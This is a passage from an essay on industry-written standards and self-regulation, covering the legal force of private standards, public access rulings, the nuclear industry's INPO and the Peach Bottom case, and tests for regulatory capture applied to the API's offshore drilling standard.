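Insurers have a similar power, because they can refuse cover or charge more when a firm does not follow a text. They also help write some of the texts. Insurers were prominent among the founders of the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, when rules for installing fire sprinklers were inconsistent. According to OSHA, many states and cities have adopted the association's electrical code. In this way, a rule that began partly to limit insurers' losses can become public law.

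Under negligence law, by contrast, nobody has to choose the text beforehand. Someone who sues over a harm has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and both sides can use industry practice as evidence. A firm that fell short of its industry's guide has to explain why, while one that followed the guide can argue that it did what competent firms do.

The classic American case on how far that argument goes is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather around midnight on 8 March 1928. An easterly gale came up the next day, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of fresh to strong winds the evening before, but the crews did not hear it because the only radios on board, which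 belonged to the masters, were not working.

The tugs' owner could point out that only one coastal line supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but held that an industry cannot set its own legal test, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable if someone maintained it. A tug with heavy barges strung out half a mile behind it could not easily manoeuvre in a storm, so it particularly needed warning of one. The court held the tugs partly liable for the loss, along with the barges, which leaked and had defective pumps.

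Industry custom is evidence of due care, but it is not conclusive, because otherwise the firms in an industry could lower their legal duty by all neglecting the same precaution. The same rule applies to written guides. A guide that omits a cheap and effective safeguard may not protect the firms that follow it, and its wide acceptance may show only that they all made the same mistake.

Hand also noted that some operators had radios and others did not, and said that where some had thought a device necessary, "they were right, and the others too slack". On that reasoning, if even one frontier developer adopts an inexpensive safeguard, people who sue its rivals have a useful argument that the rivals should have adopted it too.

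There are reasons not to rely on this too heavily. The court found no settled custom about radios, so its best-known sentences, about what it would do if there were one, went further than the dispute strictly required. The claimants also had unusually good evidence. Four other tows had put into the breakwater after a milder forecast that morning, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have done so too if he had received a report like the evening one. Someone harmed by a complicated product will often find it much harder to prove that a missing precaution would have prevented the harm. A court also cannot act on a weak norm until somebody has been hurt and sues.

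### Who may read the text

Standards bodies commonly sell their standards, which is hard to defend when a standard has legal effects. A citizen who wants to know whether a toy or a building complies with the law may have to buy the law's technical requirements from a private organisation.

Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money* describes how two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards in 2018. The Commission refused, and they sued. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, ruling that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. The decision followed naturally from the Elliott case, since it is awkward to treat a standard as part of the law while denying the public the right to see it.

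The ruling was narrower than the standards bodies had feared. In *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024), Danish Standards welcomed the court's refusal to follow its Advocate General, who had proposed denying harmonised standards any copyright. The nonprofits won access to the texts, but the court did not decide that anyone could freely republish them.

A Dutch case about cigarettes raised the issue more sharply. An EU directive limits cigarette emissions of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide, and requires laboratories to measure them by methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A foundation that campaigns against youth smoking wanted the Dutch authorities to use a different method. It argued that the ISO method understates what smokers inhale, because smokers' fingers and lips cover tiny ventilation holes in the filter. In an earlier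 ruling in the dispute, the Court of Justice had held that the ISO standards could bind the public only if the EU had published them in its *Official Journal*, and it had not done so.

In April 2026 the court held that the rule of law requires free access to the standards (*Official Journal of the European Union*, 2026). Baldari (2026) reports that access must also be effective and unrestricted. But once people, including the foundation, have such access, they cannot use another test method to challenge a cigarette's conformity, even if the *Official Journal* has never published the standards. Free access helps critics find flaws in a standard, but they still need a legislator to correct those flaws.

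CEN and CENELEC (2026), two of the three European standards bodies, again replied that the court's ruling had not affected copyright. According to the *Official Journal*'s *Case T-631/24* (2025), ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, sued the Commission. They argued that it should have consulted them and considered separately whether an overriding public interest justified disclosing international standards.

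American courts have reached a similar result through copyright law. ASTM sued the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org for posting standards that laws had incorporated by reference. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled for Public.Resource.Org, holding that publishing such standards noncommercially is fair use, an exception to copyright.

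ASTM then sued UpCodes, a company that lets anyone with an account read incorporated standards free and charges for extra tools. In April 2026 a second appeals court refused to order UpCodes to stop posting the standards while the case continued. According to the Copyright Office's summary, the court reasoned that ASTM writes standards to improve safety, whereas UpCodes posts them to tell people what the law is, which requires copying them. The court also allowed UpCodes to copy non-mandatory passages, because readers may need them to understand the rest. The ruling is preliminary, and the Copyright Alliance objects in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* that a worthy stated purpose should not by itself excuse copying a whole work.

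The standards bodies' main reply is that they need the income. ASTM funds its work by selling and licensing its standards, and if readers stop paying, it may write fewer of them or update them less often. This argument is reasonable in principle, and the court acknowledged that the public could suffer if ASTM lost substantial income. But ASTM has yet to show how large the loss would be. The court had no figures for how much of ASTM's revenue comes from standards that are part of the law, and it was unclear whether free copies of old versions reduced sales of new ones.

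A standards body that loses its sales income will have to ask governments or its members for more money, which also raises a question of independence because many members are companies that its standards affect. Public money avoids that problem. Under the cigarette ruling, the EU would be responsible for the costs of access, according to *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026). In October the Commission proposed public repositories with free access to standards developed under EU law (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026), but the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree.

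These rulings concern standards that a law gives effect to. They do little to help a reader who wants to see GAMP's AI guide without buying it, because no law names the guide. A text can therefore matter a great deal in an inspection even if the public's right to read the law doesn't cover it.

### How easily an authority can take it back

Public authorities sometimes find that a text they have relied on is too weak or out of date. How quickly they can act depends on how the text became binding in practice. The table lists the routes from easiest to hardest to reverse.

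| Route | Who can reject or change the text | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's guidance | The regulator | New guidance that drops or replaces the reference |
| Use by inspectors | The regulator | New instructions, and retraining for inspectors who learned the old text |
| "Good engineering practice" clause | The regulator, subject to challenge by employers | A decision that a provision no longer reflects good practice |
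| Negligence law | A court | A lawsuit, normally after someone has suffered harm |
| EU presumption of conformity | The European Commission | Withdrawing or restricting the reference, then finding a replacement |
| Incorporation by reference | The legislature or agency that named the text | Amending the law or regulation |
| Contracts and insurance | Usually no public authority | A new law that overrides the private terms |

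The order of these routes is a matter of judgement, and negligence is the hardest to place. A court can reject an industry's custom in a single ruling without anyone else's approval, which is a reason to rank negligence higher. But the court has to wait for a suitable case, and it then decides only whether one defendant was careless, without writing a better standard for everyone else.

The Commission can remove a harmonised standard's legal effect more quickly than it can obtain a new standard. EUbusiness reports that a European standard takes six years on average to develop, and that the Commission hopes its October proposals would cut this to four. The proposals would also let the Commission rely more on technical specifications from outside the official standards bodies, under safeguards. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the plan on behalf of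 OpenForum Europe, which advocates for open-source software, and notes that the present system has adapted poorly to fast-moving technology.

Guidance or a general clause that points to whatever the industry currently considers good practice is easy to reverse, but it lets the industry change the content without asking the regulator. OSHA therefore needs its inspectors to watch for texts that have become less protective. Incorporation by reference prevents the industry from quietly weakening the requirements, but it is slow to correct. A regulator that wants both speed and control has to read each new edition before relying on it, which takes staff who understand the subject.

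The same problem arises when the Commission wants to do without the standards bodies. Some laws let it issue "common specifications", technical requirements that it adopts itself when no suitable standard exists. The Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium asks in *Common Specifications* who would develop them, and whether the process would be as open as the one for harmonised standards. The Commission can legally replace an industry's text, but it still has to find people who can write a better one, and many of them work for the industry.

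## The argument from expertise

Defenders of industry-written guides start from the shortage of qualified authors outside the industry. Their case has four premises:

1. Firms know things about their own work that regulators do not.
2. Writing a guide together draws that knowledge out.
3. The authors' interests do not spoil the guide, or they spoil it in ways that outsiders can detect.
4. The public has no better way to get the knowledge.

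If all four are true, the public gets a better guide from the industry than from anyone else. Defenders often add that an industry can revise its guide faster than a government can revise a rule, and that firms comply more willingly with rules they helped to write. But prompt revision and full compliance do the public little good if the guide's requirements are too weak.

### What firms know and what they share

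Firms know more about their own plants than a regulator does. When the FDA wrote a safety rule for fruit juice, it observed that no two processors use the same source of materials, the same technique or identical buildings. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, add that a firm knows the weak points of its staff and equipment and is better placed to notice when conditions change.

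But firms can know more than the regulator and still know too little. In April 2010 an oil well blew out under the rig *Deepwater Horizon* in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. A few weeks earlier, reviewers had surveyed employees of Transocean, which operated the rig. They concluded that front-line crews might believe they understood all the hazards when they very likely did not. The national commission on the accident, which describes the survey in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), found the government no better prepared, with no meaningful rules on how to cement a well or test the cement. The premise that firms know more than the regulator is therefore true, but a guide based on an industry's knowledge will leave out the hazards the industry has missed.

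Firms that write a guide together can pool knowledge that no single firm has. Both the drug makers who used the software and the suppliers who wrote it eventually helped write GAMP. But no participant has to mention an embarrassing problem. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the expertise a firm needs to find a hidden hazard also helps the firm conceal it. If a problem is expensive to fix and an inspector is unlikely to spot it, the firm gains little by writing it down.

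Defenders can reply that engineers will tell their counterparts at other firms, in confidence, things they would never tell an inspector. This is often plausible, and the nuclear industry relies on such candor. But the confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to see whether the firms' interests have distorted the guide.

### Whether the authors' interests spoil the guide

The American Petroleum Institute (API) is the US oil industry's main lobbyist and also writes its technical standards. The Department of the Interior, which regulated offshore drilling, adopted many of those standards as regulations. The commission did not doubt API's expertise. But industry officials told it that API's safety standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet. API had also resisted a rule requiring every offshore operator to run a complete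 safety management system. The department announced such a rule only after the accident, almost two decades after Britain had adopted that approach. The rival account, regulatory capture, would predict this pattern.

API rejected the criticism, and its upstream director accused the commission of doubting a whole industry because of one accident (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). But the commission also had evidence that, from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. This comparison cannot separate the effect of API's standards from other differences between the two regions, but it suggests that companies could have worked more safely in the Gulf, since they were already doing so elsewhere.

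Outsiders could therefore detect the problem, and the European comparison was available before the blowout, but no one with authority acted on it until after the disaster. The commission's staff wanted to separate safety work from lobbying. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that they thought a new industry safety institute should be independent, carry out audits and have power to reward and punish, and that a lobbying group such as API should not run it.

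The claim that the public has no better source of knowledge is too strong. After the submarine USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy took 54 days to set up its own safety system, SUBSAFE. Managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office enforces compliance. When the commission reported, the Navy had not lost a submarine certified under the system. The Navy had an advantage because it operates the submarines and so already employs people who know them. A regulator of private plants would have to recruit and keep such people. That is expensive but possible, so the claim holds only where the government can't or won't pay for it.

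The record on speed is also mixed. ISPE published its guide to AI while European regulators were still drafting their annex on the subject. But an industry can also choose not to update its guide, and API's opposition to new rules slowed the government.

### When to leave the planning to firms

A regulator can use firms' knowledge without letting them choose the goal. In what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, the regulator requires each firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, and usually requires the firm to follow it. The term is broader than enforced self-regulation because it also covers plans that the regulator doesn't approve first. Coglianese and Lazer's examples include OSHA's rule for chemical plants.

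They compare this approach with two simpler ones. A regulator can prescribe equipment or methods, which works well if firms are alike and their technology changes slowly. It can also set a result, such as a limit on emissions, if it can measure the result cheaply. Leaving the planning to firms makes most sense when neither condition holds. In food processing, for example, plants differ widely, inspectors cannot see bacteria, and some meat has to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive.

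How well firms plan depends on what they expect to gain. Suppose a study of a factory's hazards costs $60,000 and has a 10% chance of finding an improvement that saves the firm $1 million. The expected saving is $100,000, so the firm does the study. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will find a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will then make the firm spend $2 million on it. The firm now expects to lose $100,000 on top of the study's cost, so it would rather not do the study.

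A regulator that enforces plans without requiring firms to write them can therefore discourage planning. Coglianese and Lazer work out what it has to enforce in each case:

| Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan then pay? | What the regulator has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with enough openness to see what the firm found |
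| No | No | Both |

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is based on the assumption that firms need a push only at the planning stage. Large users must look for ways to use less, but they need not adopt any of them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. But Coglianese and Lazer think the case in the last row of the table is probably the most common. It also demands the most of regulators, who need to see the firm's data, understand whether the plan follows from the data, and check that the firm carries out the plan.

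American food regulators struggled with this after they introduced such rules in the late 1990s. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, and 42 of those had an incomplete hazard analysis. The FDA visited fish processors once a year, and about half the time the product line it chose to inspect was not running. Three years after its rule took effect, most fish processors still had noncompliant plans.

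These figures count against the claim that firms comply willingly with rules they write for themselves. Managers may find their own rules more reasonable than the government's, as Coglianese and Lazer expect, but many of these firms had not done the basic analysis. The public may still have benefited. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10% to 60%, depending on the product, although a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall the rules caused.

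Regulators can reasonably leave planning to firms when the firms differ too much for one method, results are hard to measure, and officials can recognise a bad plan. If officials can't recognise one, the regulator is likely to get the plan that costs the firm least. An industry guide can give officials something to compare plans with, but they then need another way to judge the guide.

### An industry that inspects itself

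The best case for the argument from expertise is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO describes its work in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has continuously been a member, and there are now 22 such companies. Members' dues provide most of INPO's budget of about $110 million, and their chief executives sit on its board.

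The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, inspects plants for compliance with the law. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) develops more demanding standards with its members and judges plants against them. For instance, an industry advisory group worked with INPO's staff to develop *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, and INPO took comments from nuclear companies worldwide.

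INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The largest reviews involve about 18 to 25 experts, including people who do the same jobs at other plants. They study the plant's data beforehand, then watch its staff at work and its control-room crews handling simulated emergencies. The utility's chief executive hears the results in person at an exit meeting. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating from 1 to 5; in the 1980s, 5 was the worst rating. The reviewers take ideas home. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* put the total number of reviewers over the years at about 13,000.

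Between visits, INPO's staff check each plant's figures for early signs of decline. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, says the figures range from the performance of single components to a plant's power history over the month. Utilities can compare their own reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry.

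INPO cannot fine anyone, but a bad review has consequences, the most important being that the other chief executives find out. They meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, where the heads of poorly performing stations have to answer for their stations' performance (Claims Journal, 2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the system as "communitarian regulation" sustained by an "industrial morality". The title refers to the companies' motive, which is that an accident at one company's plant could ruin the others.

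Members also insure one another through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). They have told INPO to give NEIL its evaluation reports, and the results affect their premiums. If a utility still does not respond, INPO can go to the utility's board of directors and finally suspend its membership. If INPO discovers a violation of federal rules that the utility has not reported, it must make sure the NRC learns of it.

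### Peach Bottom

The case of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, showed how much this pressure could achieve. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

In December 1984, INPO's reviewers found clear evidence of decline at the plant and told the chief executive. A year later they rated the plant 5, and Pate called its standards "unacceptably low". The company's managers were defensive. In October 1986 the reviewers saw some improvement and changed the rating from 5 to 4.

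On 31 March 1987, less than six months later, the NRC ordered the plant to shut because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's own investigators heard that nearly every control-room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point. Some had played video games or fought with rubber bands. The reports came from engineers the company had hired from General Electric to make its operators more professional. The engineers went to the NRC after they had told the company's managers and nothing had changed.

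INPO correctly identified weak management more than two years before the shutdown, which supports the claim that people from the industry can recognise trouble early. But it did not discover on its visits how badly the operators behaved, and its warnings did not change the company. The NRC criticised the same managers in 1986 and also got no results until it used its power to close the plant.

After the shutdown, INPO increased its pressure on the company. It rated the plant 5 again in September 1987 and told the board that the company's recovery plan would not produce lasting change. In the January letter, Pate blamed senior managers for scapegoating the operators and called for new people from outside. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin replied that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but accepted that management was fully responsible.

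The company had a different chief executive by September 1988, when the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) wrote to the NRC about Peach Bottom. That month, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988) agreed that its fine on the company was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility. Its chairman, Zech (1988), promised that the plant would stay closed until the commission was satisfied that it was safe. INPO's letter probably contributed to the change of chief executive, but the plant was already closed when the directors read it.

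### What the performance figures show

American nuclear plants run much more reliably than they used to. INPO reports that the typical plant's capability factor, roughly the share of its maximum output that it can supply, is now above 93%. Industrial accidents and workers' radiation doses are close to record lows. But emergency shutdowns, known as scrams, rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO says its goal of halving serious equipment and operating failures by 2030 is "proving to be challenging".

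It is hard to say how much of the long improvement is due to INPO, because every utility joined and there are no American plants outside it to compare. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits INPO along with the utilities' own safety culture, a strong regulator and the NRC's greater attention to risk. Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. Place told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that a simple scram costs about $10 million. Camacho also cites 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full power to INPO's work. This evidence is useful, but it depends on the model's assumptions about what would have happened without INPO. Reliability is also an imperfect guide to the risk of a rare,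 severe accident.

Outsiders can't settle the matter because INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential. INPO argues that employees would not speak frankly to reviewers if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This is a good reason, and the reviews would probably be worse without confidentiality. But it also prevents people who live near a plant from learning its rating, and independent researchers from testing whether the ratings predict trouble. The public relies instead on the NRC, which can use some of INPO's data and observe its evaluations if the utility agrees.

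Critics have argued that the NRC in turn relied too much on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The NRC closed Peach Bottom that year, so the complaint was at least exaggerated. But the NRC's work does overlap with INPO's. The NRC accepts training programmes that a board within INPO's system has accredited, and a former NRC official told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority.

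### Why it worked for nuclear power

INPO's members had an unusually strong reason to care about one another's mistakes, because the public tends to judge nuclear power as a whole. The reaction to Three Mile Island kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades. INPO also had few enough members for their chief executives to meet in one room, and their plants were similar enough for an engineer from one to judge another. Scientific American's *Safety First* noted that offshore drilling rigs use a wider range of technology than nuclear plants do, and that oil companies might need an antitrust exemption to inspect one another.

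INPO's structure helped too. Its reviewers came back regularly and saw the work for themselves, so a utility could not satisfy them with a good plan alone. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, so it avoids the conflict of interest that damaged API's standards. A utility that ignored INPO's reviewers also faced an insurer that read their reports and a regulator that could close its plant.

Peach Bottom suggests that federal authority is what makes INPO work, which Claims Journal denied. Peer pressure may be enough for a company already willing to improve, but Peach Bottom's operator resisted for more than two years and changed only after the NRC had shut the plant down. The AI industry, or any other, could not count on the same results if it copied INPO's reviews without a comparable regulator behind them.

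Both the shared motive and the regulator's role are now changing. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Most of the newcomers have never built a reactor, so they have not seen what INPO did for the older plants. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. One of the start-ups, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

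## What regulatory capture is and how to tell when it has happened

People who distrust industry-written rules usually worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Critics have accused the American Petroleum Institute (API) of this over its offshore standards, and they now accuse AI companies of it. A rule that a firm helped to write will nearly always suit the firm in some respect, so showing that the firm benefited is not enough to prove capture.

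### From Stigler to a stricter test

The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Government subsidies attract new firms that want a share, so an industry often does better if the government keeps rivals out, holds back substitute products or fixes prices. For example, when Stigler wrote, the board that licensed American airlines had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938.

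Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. Later writers attached it to his argument. An essay for ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, with Stigler's line about acquired regulation as the main example.

Stigler's method has a weakness too. Stigler looked at who gained from a rule and inferred that the rule existed for their sake. But every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. The economist Roger Noll made this objection in 1989, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, built a stricter definition around it. On their account, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards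 its own. Someone who alleges capture should show three things:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests taking it from the statutes the legislature has passed, so capture means departing from the law's purpose. This works well for drug factories, where Congress has said what it wants, but is less helpful where the legislature has not yet decided.

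A motive does not prove intent. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a son quarrelling with his father a few days before the father's death, the police would have a suspect, but no court would convict on the quarrel alone. They say the old airline board probably comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find it hard to prove that the airlines caused the shift.

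Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the industry has made a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think most of the recent alarm concerns the opposite problem, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They call this corrosive capture, and abolishing the rules would do little to fix it.

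### Influence, agreement and weakness

Industry can influence a regulator without capturing it. Drug makers got much of what they wanted when the FDA relaxed its rules on electronic records in 2003. But if the FDA was right that the extra paperwork did nothing for public health, the public lost nothing from the industry's influence.

Sometimes a regulator and an industry want the same thing. Nuclear utilities and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both want fewer emergency shutdowns, so the commission could adopt a standard that reduces them without anyone pushing it to.

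Regulators can also fail without industry influence. The FDA's inspectors visited fish processors too rarely to see much of their work. Calling that capture would require evidence that the processors had worked to keep the visits rare.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as something that happens to regulation, and an industry-written practice guide is not regulation. A trade association that publishes a weak guide has therefore captured nothing until a regulator relies on it. An investigator has to examine both how the committee wrote the guide and why the regulator accepted it, because the industry may have behaved well at one stage and badly at the other.

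### Four ways it can happen

In the crudest form of capture, a firm gives an official money, or the prospect of a good job, in return for a favourable decision. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications regulator that made a series of decisions the industry liked. Just over a year later, a commissioner who had cast a pivotal vote left to become a vice-president at a regulated company. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible there but not proved, since a company may also hire a former official for their knowledge.

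In the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's account, information capture happens when firms with large staffs gain an advantage over everyone else by giving regulators so much technical information to read. This can happen even when none of the information is false. A consumer group with one part-time volunteer cannot answer 400 pages of engineering analysis in a month, so the regulator hears only from people who can.

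Complexity can shut people out of a policy debate even when the volume of information is modest. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues (*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, 2024) that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to disputing the military's strategy using statistics that only the military can produce. A policy expert at a British think tank said that a question in which many groups have a stake can become one that only technicians discuss.

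Cultural capture, a term from the legal scholar James Kwak, occurs when officials come to see problems as the industry does because they identify with its people, know them socially or admire their success. It requires no payment or paperwork. Kwak describes financial regulators who identified with the industry they supervised. The idea is much older than the term. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because it would become more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Historians have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that Olney expected capture to happen.

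Cultural influence fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture awkwardly, because an official whose outlook has slowly changed may not know it, and the firms may not have planned it. Carpenter and Moss accept that if firms did not set out to shape the official's outlook for private gain, the result is not capture. The public is no better protected in that case, so a regulator has reason to guard against cultural influence whether or not it counts as capture.

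Finally, a firm may support a rule because the rule hurts its rivals more. Suppose a new audit costs every company $2 million a year. A company with sales of $1 billion will barely notice, but a competitor with sales of $10 million may close. If the competitor's customers bring the large company $3 million a year in extra profit, it gains $1 million a year from a rule that it also has to obey, whether or not the audit makes anyone safer. The accusation that the leading AI companies are forming a "cartel" is of this type.

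American railways in the 1930s stood to gain from limits on the weight of trucks, which were taking their short-haul freight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Concern for the roads cannot explain this, because a truck does no extra damage by passing a second station. Stigler also compared states and found looser limits where the railways' average haul was longer, so that trucks threatened them less, and where farmers owned more trucks and the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This pattern is consistent with pressure from the railways, but the two-station rule is better evidence because it is hard to think of another reason for it.

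### What to look for in a committee

In a committee that writes standards, each mechanism would leave different traces, and most of the traces could also have an innocent explanation.

| Mechanism | Evidence that would point to it | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Material reward | A member drops an objection soon after an affected firm offers a job, grant or contract | New test results answered the objection |
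| Information capture | Long technical submissions arrive just before a vote, members without technical staff stop commenting, or a firm withholds data that members request | The subject is complicated, or the data contain real trade secrets |
| Cultural capture | Members accept a claim from a prestigious company but demand proof of similar claims from others | The company's past claims have proved reliable |
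| Raising rivals' costs | A firm proposes a requirement that it already meets and opposes a cheaper one that is equally safe | The cheaper requirement performs worse in use |

An investigator can find this evidence only if the committee keeps successive drafts, the objections to them, its replies, and a record of who pays each member. The US government's definition of a consensus standard requires part of this, but the definition does not apply to GAMP. Someone who has only the published guide can work out who gains from it, but that is Stigler's method again.

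An industry majority on a standards committee makes capture possible but doesn't prove it happened. Critics often object that companies hold most of the seats, as they do about the EU's committee on AI standards. The evidence of capture is in what happened to particular requirements, such as a test that was in the third draft but missing from the fourth.

### The API's offshore standard

The rules for offshore drilling are unusually well documented, because the regulator published its proposals and a national commission investigated the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout of April 2010. The commission concluded that the American Petroleum Institute's ability to set reliable safety standards was "compromised by its role as the industry's principal lobbyist", as quoted in ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission*. This conflict of interest is a reason to suspect capture, and the dispute over one rule shows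 how much more the evidence can establish.

In 1991 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), then the federal offshore regulator, began work on a rule that would require every operator to run a safety and environmental management programme, a company-wide system for finding and controlling hazards. Late that year API asked MMS to wait while it developed its own standard. MMS agreed, and its staff took part in API's committee for the next two years.

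API published the result, Recommended Practice 75, in May 1993. According to the commission, as quoted in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report*, the first edition lacked a key element of standard process safety management and did not cover drilling rigs. MMS spent the following years encouraging companies to adopt the practice voluntarily.

MMS tried again in 2006 and formally proposed a mandatory rule in June 2009. API opposed it. *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) summarises API's arguments: the industry had an admirable safety record, voluntary programmes could suit each company's culture, and a detailed plan on paper would not ensure better performance. In a joint comment letter, the Offshore Operators Committee and American Petroleum Institute (2009) said they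 represented the companies responsible for essentially all oil and gas production in the Gulf's federal waters.

The American Petroleum Institute (API) complained that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had rewritten parts of API's Recommended Practice 75 in a confusing way. On 27 April 2010, a week after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, API's *Straight Talk about Safety Rules* (2010) still recommended that MMS suspend the rulemaking and continue with the voluntary programme. The government issued the rule anyway in October. The final version, in the Federal Register (2010), incorporated Recommended Practice 75 by reference and made it mandatory.

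When we apply Carpenter and Moss's proposed test to this history, the public interest is fairly easy to identify. Everyone involved said they wanted fewer deaths and spills, and API disputed only whether a mandatory rule would achieve that.

The policy also clearly shifted. MMS planned a binding rule but ended up, for almost two decades, with a voluntary guide whose first edition left out the rigs. Harm to the public is harder to prove, though the much higher death rate in American than in European waters suggests it. A good record like the one API could point to can mislead. BP, which operated the well, reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and investigators found that the company had paid attention to individual injuries while neglecting the hazards that cause disasters. BP's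 drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent until the blowout.

But the rule might not have prevented the blowout. Reviewers who surveyed the rig a few weeks earlier found it "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management", although 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The commission traced the accident to particular decisions about the well's design and cement and to poor communication among three companies, and a company with a complete safety programme can still make those mistakes.

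The public record shows that API asked for the delay and later argued against the rule in writing. Its intent is less certain. The commission said that API regularly resisted such rules because they could make operations more costly. API gave other reasons, and at least one was true: a paper plan does not guarantee safe work. Some of its members may have believed that the voluntary programme was working. For this to count as capture under the definition, the industry must have known that it was pushing policy away from the public interest, and that is rarely clear from letters to a regulator.

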